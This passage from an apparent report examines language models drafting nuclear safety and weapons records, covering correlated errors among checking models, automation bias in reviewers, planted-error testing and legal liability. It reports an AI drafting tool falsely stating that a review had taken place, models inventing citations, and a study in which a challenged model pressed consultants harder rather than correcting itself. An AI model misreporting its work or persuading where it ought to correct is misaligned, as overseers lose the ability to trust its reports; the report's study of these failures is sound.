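|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 38 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 74 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 128 |
| 1 | 10% | 200 |

The second check is still worth having at a correlation of 0.3, because it reduces the number of remaining wrong summaries from 200 to 74. But a manager who assumed the two checks were independent would expect only 20 to remain.

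This is common-cause failure, as at Minot, but in software. Engineers in the 1980s hoped to avoid it by having separate teams write the same program. Some proposed testing the programs on huge numbers of inputs and accepting any output on which the programs agreed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea in the experiment Butler and Finelli later cited. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other.

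Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that the researchers' formula predicts for programs that fail independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

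Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result remains relevant because language models also tend to share errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, two of them should miss fewer errors in total, but when one misses an error, the other is more likely to miss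 it too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task close to citation checking. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

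The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A cautious user could accept an answer only when all nine agree. They agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. This rule reduced the error rate from 28 to 9.1 per cent, but left more than two thirds of the items undecided. Some of the 29 may be debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

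Voting among models can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. For a nuclear record, sending any disagreement to an expert would make more sense than letting the majority decide, though Kohli's figures suggest that the expert could have a lot to review.

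Even measuring the correlation between each pair of models is not enough to calculate the reliability of a large panel. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas an estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number of problems, so this evidence is limited.

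Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge from models' internal activity whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both checks in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of false statements, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. For two checks that each miss 10 per cent, the formula gives a similarly small drop in the share that both miss, from about 4.2 to 3.3 per cent.

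Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same material. In Mandelli's system, the second model checks sentences against the passages that the first one used. If those passages describe another reactor's fuel, the second model would approve the wrong enrichment even if it worked perfectly. The system also uses the same similarity software to find passages and to check the finished sentences, so a weakness in that software affects both steps.

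A better second check would go back to the original documents and search them differently. Missile warning combines radar with infrared because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way, and a rule that compares numbers with a controlled database is useful for the same reason. The rule is independent of the model only if the database contains none of that model's output.

Licensing could create this problem on a larger scale. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) proposes that AI agents handle the questions and answers between a reactor applicant and the NRC, and describes a demonstration on one reactor subsystem. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that AI has already shortened the NRC's reviews. If similar models on both sides read the same public documents, the regulator's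 software is more likely to miss an applicant's error. An NRC engineer who recalculates the result from the plant's data would be a more independent check than a second model.

### Errors in the sources

A check against a source can't find an error in the source. The model cited the wrong table for Farley's design pressure, and software would have approved the citation because the plant's safety analysis report refers to the same table.

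An outdated source causes a similar problem. Mandelli's system labels the most recent version of a document in its store as active. If nobody uploads an amendment that changes the reactor's permitted power, the previous version stays active, and a draft with the old limit passes every test. In its pilot, the system detected the outdated power figure only because another chapter had a different one.

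Missing information is the hardest to detect. The department's spokesperson attributed gaps in the Everstar draft to its inputs, since preliminary safety analyses are incomplete by nature. Software can report such a gap when somebody has listed the topic in advance, but it can't report a test that nobody listed or scanned. Suppose a valve failed a cold-weather test in 1974 and the only report is in a box, unscanned. A model could correctly write that the archive contains no record of a failure, and an engineer could reasonably take that to mean the valve had never failed. To discover the failure, someone would have to read the report in the box or test the valve again.

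## Why human reviewers miss errors, and how review can be improved

Automatic checks leave some errors in a draft, and nearly every proposal for using language models in nuclear work relies on an expert to catch them. *AutoSAM* (2026), for example, describes an AI agent that reads engineering documents and prepares the input for SAM, a program that simulates how heat and coolant move through a reactor. It requires manual review and leaves the user responsible for correctness. Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, gives commanders similar advice in *Trust but Verify*, which compares language models to junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation.

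Human review works only if reviewers notice the mistakes. In experiments they catch many, but the share they catch is smaller when a machine has already given them an answer, and smaller still when mistakes are rare.

### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, such as when a technician removes a good part because an assistant gave the wrong expiry date. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, such as when an engineer overlooks a hazard that a drafted safety analysis doesn't mention.

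*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps probably overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions would have raised the higher figures.

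Participants in an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* also made errors of omission. They searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around likely targets. People who overestimated the AI's accuracy did much worse on images where the target had no box, because they didn't search the rest of the image thoroughly.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. A reviewer makes the same kind of mistake by striking out a correct expiry date because a chatbot supplied it.

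### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people responded to advice on a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail.

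After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

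In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was about 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

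A changed answer may have been a correction, since the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about reliance on advice than about experts overlooking errors.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per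 cent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

The researchers also classed about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. Their totals suggest that this figure includes trials in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of aversion.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, although the two surveys were three years apart. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct something the adviser had left out.

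### Experts who check a machine's work

Recognising aircraft is very different from reading a safety analysis. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied a more similar task by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to correct a mark on a student's work. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers could work out the right mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

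When teachers saw a colleague's mark of 5 for work that deserved 8, their own marks were off by 1.4 points on average. The AI label increased this error by an estimated 22 per cent, though the raw difference between the groups was nearer 14 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference. The teachers seem to have accepted a harsh mark from a machine more readily than a generous one. If engineers do the same, they might question a plutonium limit that looks high but accept one that is needlessly low.

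Doctors have done better at catching errors in text from language models. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE. However, the 6.5 per cent figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

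Review also helps with medical notes that software drafts from speech. *For the record*, a review of such tools, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked the notes. Omissions may be especially hard to find. A doctor who checks a note has usually just seen the patient, but an engineer who checks a summary of a 1974 valve test has no memory of the test to compare it with.

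Reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than lack of effort. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses assessed patients with AI predictions. The nurses did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and the researchers did not attribute this to laziness. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) says the team recommends that organisations test the people and the algorithm together, with good, mediocre and poor output.

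Outside experiments, many people don't seem to check model output at all. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in scientific papers in 2025, even though anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two and developers tell users to verify what their models write.

The evidence is thinnest for the professions most relevant here. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, found no paper that evaluated whether AI support made intelligence decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments that sound authoritative. The report on the Chinese ship is consistent with that warning, but the article makes its case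 by argument rather than experiment.

No published experiment appears to have studied nuclear staff checking a language model's drafts. The NRC acknowledges that much of its guidance on human performance comes from aviation, defence and other fields, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) studied licensed operators in a simulator, but it covered five crews and did not involve AI.

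### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did.

People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that in both jobs the target is often present in well below 1 per cent of real cases.

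Unlike someone searching an X-ray, someone reading a report goes through the text in order and can check each number against a source. But the reader also has to decide when to stop checking, and after 200 correct figures in a row is strongly tempted to skip the next one.

### When a better model makes review harder

A better model makes errors rarer, which alone should lower the share that reviewers catch. Reviewers also come to trust the model more. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. In the experiment with boxes around letters, a more accurate AI improved people's overall results, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

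Reviewers may also fall out of practice. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports a study in which reliance on AI made people worse at detecting fake news. An engineer who no longer calculates limits could similarly become slower to recognise an implausible limit.

None of this means that a better model makes the final record worse. The number of errors left in it is

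escaped errors = statements × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 statements and gets 2 per cent wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. A new model gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, but the reviewers become less alert.

| Model and review | Errors | Share caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| New model, somewhat weaker review | 50 | 70% | 15 |
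| New model, at the break-even point | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| New model, much weaker review | 50 | 50% | 25 |

Reviewers used to miss 10 per cent of errors. Because the error rate has fallen to a quarter of its old level, the record still improves as long as they now miss less than 40 per cent. A model that got fewer than 0.2 per cent of statements wrong would leave fewer errors in the record than the old arrangement did, even if nobody reviewed its work.

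Wolfe's experiment suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, but that this effect alone seldom cancels the benefit of having fewer errors. In 10,000 images, people would miss 7% of targets (350 of 5,000) if half the images contained one, and 30% (30 of 100) if only 1% did.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find. Suppose 150 of the old model's 200 errors were obvious, like a reactor power thirty times too high, and reviewers caught all of those and 30 of the other 50. If the new model avoids only the obvious errors, reviewers who are just as careful as before will catch 60 per cent of errors instead of 90, and will still miss 20. The record will contain as many errors as before, even though the model makes only a quarter as many.

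A site might also use the better model for more work. If the model wrote 30,000 statements containing 150 errors, and reviewers caught 70 per cent of those errors, they would miss 45.

### How long to keep checking

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks how long a sensible reviewer should check a draft. Let q be the chance that the draft contains a serious error, and κ the average time needed to find it. After V minutes, the chance that an error is present and still undiscovered is q × e^(−V/κ). Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the cost of dealing with the error later and R is the cost of fixing it now. Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile when

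q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error, and the right side does not contain q, the model's error rate. A reviewer who follows this rule therefore lets through the same share whether the model is fairly good or very good. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes. About 0.85 per cent of drafts go out wrong, whether the model gets 20 per cent or 2 per cent of them wrong. The better model cuts checking time from about 16 minutes to 4. A better model makes the final drafts more accurate only if its error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

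How long a reviewer keeps checking depends heavily on how serious they think a missed error would be. A reviewer who expects a missed error to mean an hour's rework would stop when 10 per cent of drafts still contained an error. But a wrong safety limit may harm someone else decades later, so reviewers need to know what each figure is for.

A reviewer's trust in the drafts also affects how many errors get through. By the same formula, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are lets through ten times as many, provided the reviewer still checks at all. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked business briefs containing nine figures. The reviewer passed no wrong figures when it was told the true error rate, but when it was falsely told that the drafts were ten times more accurate than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 per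 cent of briefs. People may respond differently.

### Working out critical values first

One remedy is for reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the model's. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language-model answers, lists this among several techniques that interrupt people before they accept a recommendation.

In the hypothetical plutonium store, a verifier who had already worked out a limit of 2,000 grams would notice at once that the draft gave 8,300. This method also helps find omissions, because an engineer who lists the expected hazards before reading a draft can see which ones are missing.

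All the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gave an answer before they saw any advice, and many still changed it. Answering first therefore does not make people immune to advice, but the experiment can't show how much it helps, because no group saw the advice first. An engineer with a written calculation should also be harder to sway than someone who saw an aircraft for seven seconds.

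This method is slow, so a site would probably reserve it for the most important figures. At ten minutes each, 20 figures would take a little over three hours.

### Planting errors

Airports test their screeners by adding images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags. The software tells screeners at once when they have found a planted threat. US screeners whose monthly score falls too low need more training. A records office could test its reviewers in the same way by adding known errors to drafts.

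Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and inserted extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets that students found from 68 to 76 per cent, without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the planted target, but didn't examine more of each display.

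That explains the method's main weakness, which is that reviewers may get better at finding only the kinds of error that are planted. When Becker and colleagues asked students to look for two letters but planted only one, detection of the other did not improve. A site that planted only wrong numbers could train its reviewers to find only wrong numbers. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they increased false alarms.

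Errors planted to test reviewers should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the remaining seven by deleting a passage.

A site can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts. Suppose it plants 50, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 24 real errors. Their detection rate is about 80 per cent, so the drafts probably contained 24 / 0.8, or 30, real errors, and six remain. With only 50 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent, which would leave between 3 and 12 real errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

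Staff must plant errors only in copies of the drafts and keep a list of them. In 1979, test data reached a live system at NORAD and caused a false alert.

### Sources beside claims

Putting the source next to each claim makes checking quicker. In Lijo's example, if the average time to find an error fell from 5 minutes to 1, the share of drafts sent out with errors would fall from 0.85 to 0.17 per cent. Similarly, AutoSAM's agent first lists every extracted value with its source, so that the engineer can correct the list before the software creates the final input file.

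Sources seem to help reviewers more than explanations do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. A fluent explanation gives readers another reason to believe the model without giving them a source to check.

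Readers still have to open the source and understand it. *VArify* notes that long lists of citations can create a lot of work, and that even specialists have trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The display should also show the plant's name and the document's revision, so a reviewer can tell a template's figure from the plant's own.

Asking a model to justify its answers is an unreliable way to catch errors. In the cardiology trial, the medical model AMIE corrected its hallucinations when doctors asked about them. But Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which, when consultants challenged a model's mistakes, it tried harder to persuade them instead of correcting itself.

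Warnings are easy to add and may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in experiments that people absorbed less of an AI's bias when they were warned, though the participants were not experts. A standing notice to check the output seems to have limited effect, judging by the number of invented citations in published papers.

### Volume, time and authority

A reviewer with eight hours can spend ten minutes on each of 48 figures. If a language model produces 480 figures, the reviewer must either spend one minute on each or skip nine in ten. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers in this position keep approving work at the normal rate, so the review looks the same from outside, but they pass some of the work in batches and judge the rest by signs such as the applicant's reputation.

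This is an argument, not an experimental result, but a manager can test it by measuring how long reviewers spend on each document and how many planted errors they find as the workload grows. If detection falls, the site can limit how many drafts enter review each day. This gives up some of the model's speed, but part of that speed was not a real gain if nobody was reading the drafts.

Reviewers also need enough authority to send a draft back. There is less evidence on this, but the Greek teachers who saw the AI as capable and responsible for the mark were more likely to leave its harsh score unchanged. A site could therefore make clear that the reviewer is responsible for the figure and that a missing source is enough reason to reject it. The reviewer should not have to prove that the model is wrong. Managers could also avoid judging reviewers by how many documents they approve, and extend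 the deadline when a reviewer rejects a draft.

### The two-person rule

Under the US military's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. The rule mainly protects against one person tampering with a weapon or trying to use it without authority, but it also catches honest mistakes, such as a technician reaching for the wrong cable.

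The two-person rule works because each person can watch what the other does, but two people reading the same draft can't watch the model choose its sources. If the model took a figure from the analysis for a different room, both readers see only a tidy calculation. They are likely to find the same sentences plausible and so miss many of the same errors, much as two similar language models do. Each may also rely on the other to read carefully, as the crews at Minot may have done.

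The evidence on pairs of searchers is mixed. Two people working together did not find more rare targets in Wolfe's experiments, but Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader helped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than double screening, the common practice of having two people read each mammogram. This favours double screening, but mammogram readers look at the original image, not a machine's summary of it.

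Two reviewers would be more independent if they did different work. One could derive the critical values from the original documents without seeing the draft, while the other reads the draft and looks for missing hazards. They would compare their findings only after both had finished, and settle any disagreement by checking the original documents. The Air Force's check before a crew installs a warhead has a similar strength, because both people look at the warhead itself.

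## Who answers for an error

Somebody has to answer for an error that gets past every reviewer. In the Idaho drafting test, AiVA wrote that the design conditions of Farley's control rod drive mechanisms "have been reviewed" for higher power, although nobody had reviewed them. Suppose a model puts the same sentence in a real application. A contractor's engineer signs the section, an officer of the operating company swears to the whole application, and the NRC approves it. A year later, an inspector asks to see the review.

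### The operator's duty to be accurate

The operator is the first to answer for an error. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9) requires anything an operator or applicant tells the agency to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The same applies to records the operator has to keep, so a false maintenance entry can break the rule even if nobody sends it to the NRC.

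The rule has no exception for honest mistakes. In the 1970s the NRC fined the Virginia Electric and Power Company over its statements and omissions about a geological fault under its North Anna site. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that a false statement could be punishable even if the company did not know it was false, and that omissions counted too. An operator therefore can't defend the sentence about the review by showing that a model wrote it and everyone believed it.

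Operators must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety. An operator breaks this part of the rule only if it has recognised the information's significance and failed to report it. The two-day period therefore does not begin until someone at the plant works out what the missing review means.

NRC regulations require an authorised officer to sign an application for a licence or a licence amendment under oath or affirmation. A false statement under oath is a crime only if it is a lie, so an officer who sincerely relied on the engineer has probably committed no offence. The oath still gives the officer a personal reason to ask how the staff checked the draft.

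### Mistakes, carelessness and lies

How severely the NRC treats a false statement depends on its consequences and on the state of mind behind it. The NRC (2026) put a revised Enforcement Policy into effect on 27 February. Wright, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, had approved the draft, with edits, as the agency's chairman. The draft ranks violations from level I, the most serious, to level IV:

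| What the NRC would probably have done had it known the truth | Deliberate or careless | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the work, or taken other immediate action to protect the public | Level I | Level II |
| Reconsidered its position, or made a substantial further inquiry | Level II | Level III |

Careless disregard counts as heavily as lying in this table. The draft defines it as reckless indifference, in which a person knows that an action may break a requirement and goes ahead without finding out. An engineer who knows that language models invent reviews, and signs without asking whether this one took place, comes close to that definition, but an engineer who asked a colleague and got a wrong answer does not. Most real cases would fall between these two, such as an engineer who checked every number in the section but took the sentence about the review on trust.

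The NRC would certainly have asked for the missing review, so the false sentence would probably be a level III violation if it was an honest mistake and level II if it was careless. The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. Under the draft's formula, a power reactor's base penalty would be about $185,000 at level III and $296,000 at level II.

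The NRC rarely fines anyone. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that 56 of the more serious enforcement actions in 2025, or 79 per cent, ended in a notice of violation without a fine. Twelve carried proposed fines totalling $203,400, less than the maximum for one violation on one day. Operators have more to fear from a shutdown or losing the NRC's trust than from a fine.

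The NRC's policy is to hold operators responsible for their employees, contractors and vendors. It normally acts against a person without an NRC licence, such as a contractor's engineer, only for deliberate misconduct, and typically not when poor training or inadequate procedures caused the person's error. If it does act, it can bar the person from NRC-licensed work, normally for up to five years. It can also issue the contractor a notice of violation for deliberate misconduct and separately cite the operator for failing to oversee the contractor.

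The regulator is almost never liable in court for its errors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the government because the NRC had not warned it about a similar incident at another reactor. An appeals court threw the case out in 1984 because federal law protects agencies from damages claims over this kind of discretionary decision. If SimplifAI's summary didn't mention the missing review and an NRC reviewer didn't notice, Congress or the agency's inspector general could demand an explanation, but the operator could not shift the blame to the NRC.

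### What a signature certifies

The signer's responsibility has been tested more thoroughly in law than in engineering, because so many lawyers have filed invented citations. The NRC's own judges received a filing with a similar problem in 2025, when a member of the public who was not a lawyer opposed a change to the fire-protection schedule at the Palisades reactor in Michigan. The first petition was 185 pages long and was filed 12 days after the NRC announced the request for the change. It contained quotations that did not appear in the documents cited, and a leftover chatbot line offering to format the section.

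The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) treated a filing that cited nonexistent passages as the first case of its kind at the NRC. The judges had spent "myriad hours" looking for those passages. They had warned everyone beforehand that they would take a signature as certifying that the signer had independently checked the references, and they held that it did not matter whether the errors came from a chatbot or from careless drafting. They issued only a formal admonition because this seemed to be a first offence and the petitioner had asked to withdraw.

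Courts and other tribunals have reached the same view. ASBCA's *Use of AI*, a notice from the board that hears military contract disputes, allows parties to draft with AI but holds them responsible for accuracy. The licensing board cites fines of $6,000 and $10,000 in other cases. Smith Anderson's *You Can’t Spell Sanction without “A” and “I”* describes a company that lost three contract protests after repeatedly citing decisions that did not exist. A low error rate is a good reason to buy a tool, but it doesn't excuse a false statement. A New York lawyer who filed 23 fake citations told the court that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

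Tribunals are less consistent about the second signer. In one Wyoming case the court fined three lawyers whose names were on a motion, although only one had drafted it. The National Law Review describes another case in which a lawyer was sanctioned for nine erroneous citations, but co-counsel who admitted not checking them was not. Nuclear sites that rely on a second signature should specify what it certifies.

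These cases settle who is responsible, but they don't show that punishment makes people check, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers would have filed without it. The New York lawyer filed many of the false citations after a warning. Errors are also easier to detect in court, where the opposing side has a strong reason to look up each case. A weapons archive has no opposing side, and hardly anyone outside it is allowed to read the documents.

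### Energy Department contractors

Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's nuclear sites, including the weapons laboratories. The department enforces its safety rules against them under 10 CFR 820, which contains a duty of accuracy much like the NRC's. If a contractor's engineer signed the plutonium limit that was four times too high, the department could investigate even though its own staff had approved the limit.

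eCFR's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* gives officials strong powers to find out what happened. They can subpoena records held in automated systems, which would include a chatbot's logs if anyone had kept them. They can also order a special report, whose author must certify under penalty of perjury that it is true and complete. The remedies include fines, required corrections, and changing or cancelling a contract. The department itself does not count as a "person" under the rule, so it can't be penalised for approving the wrong limit.

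The fines exist because the government protects these contractors from the cost of compensating the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it pays the public's claims after a nuclear accident, up to a limit that is now roughly $16 billion, even when the contractor was negligent. Few companies would accept the work without this indemnity, but it also removes much of the financial reason to be careful. When Congress renewed the scheme in 1988, it therefore added civil penalties for breaking nuclear safety rules, and criminal penalties for doing so knowingly and wilfully.

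According to a Department of Energy (DOE) rule notice, the civil penalties apply to indemnified contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, but the law originally exempted seven institutions, including the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos and Livermore. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts, though a non-profit contractor still can't be fined more in a year than it earns in fees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Statement of Enforcement Policy* (2010) gives a maximum of $150,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have since raised. Such a fine is small beside a laboratory's budget, so the threat to the contractor's fee and contract probably matters more.

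### Weapons units

In the armed forces, commanders answer for what their units do or fail to do, whether or not they personally handled the record. After the flight of live warheads from Minot, the Air Force relieved three colonels of command, including the commander of the bomb wing at Minot and an officer at Barksdale. About 65 airmen lost their certification for nuclear work.

The mistaken shipment to Taiwan led to discipline further up. Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads, and eight generals and nine colonels received letters of reprimand, admonishment or concern. Many of these officers had held logistics posts and had never seen the boxes.

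If a commander tells a maintenance squadron to use an AI agent and gives it too few people to check the output, the Taiwan precedent suggests that both the commander and the sergeant who signed the form should answer for the result. The company that built the agent is outside the chain of command, so military discipline doesn't apply to it.

### The model's supplier

Suppliers of language models mostly disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users, users had to check output before relying on it, and the company's liability was limited to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year. Business contracts often have a similar cap. The weapons laboratories negotiate their own contracts and may get better terms, but those contracts are generally not public.

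Such a cap leaves nearly all the loss with the customer. Suppose the missing review forces the reactor to shut for five days, at a cost of $1 million a day, and the operator pays $200,000 a year for the drafting tool. If the supplier's liability is limited to a year's fees, the operator can recover at most 4 per cent of its loss.

Price-Anderson also protects suppliers after a nuclear accident, because its insurance and indemnity cover anyone legally liable for harm to the public. NRC rules require companies that supply safety-related parts and services to report serious defects, but an ordinary commercial product is exempt until a company dedicates it for nuclear use, and that company then takes on the duty. An AI company may therefore have no nuclear reporting duty if it discovers that its latest model invents reviews more often than the previous one.

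Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would divide liability between developers and users in opposing ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It could also make customers liable if they substantially modified the system, so a laboratory that added its own documents, prompts and search software would have to consider whether those additions counted as substantial modification. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from many lawsuits when a professional uses their tool to serve a client, provided they publish specified information about how it works and fails. That would leave more of the liability with people such as the contractor's engineer. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

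European Union rules that apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for defects without being at fault. The rules exclude nuclear accidents covered by international liability conventions, and they mainly protect private individuals, so they would give a reactor operator little protection.

For a nuclear site, the right to information is probably more useful than the right to damages. A contract could require the supplier to announce every model change, disclose known defects and keep old versions available for investigations. A supplier is much more likely to accept these terms than unlimited liability, and they would help the site find an error before it caused a loss.

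### The moral crumple zone

The engineer's name is therefore on the false sentence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 article that people in this position often take the blame for automated systems they barely control. Elish calls them a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they absorb protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

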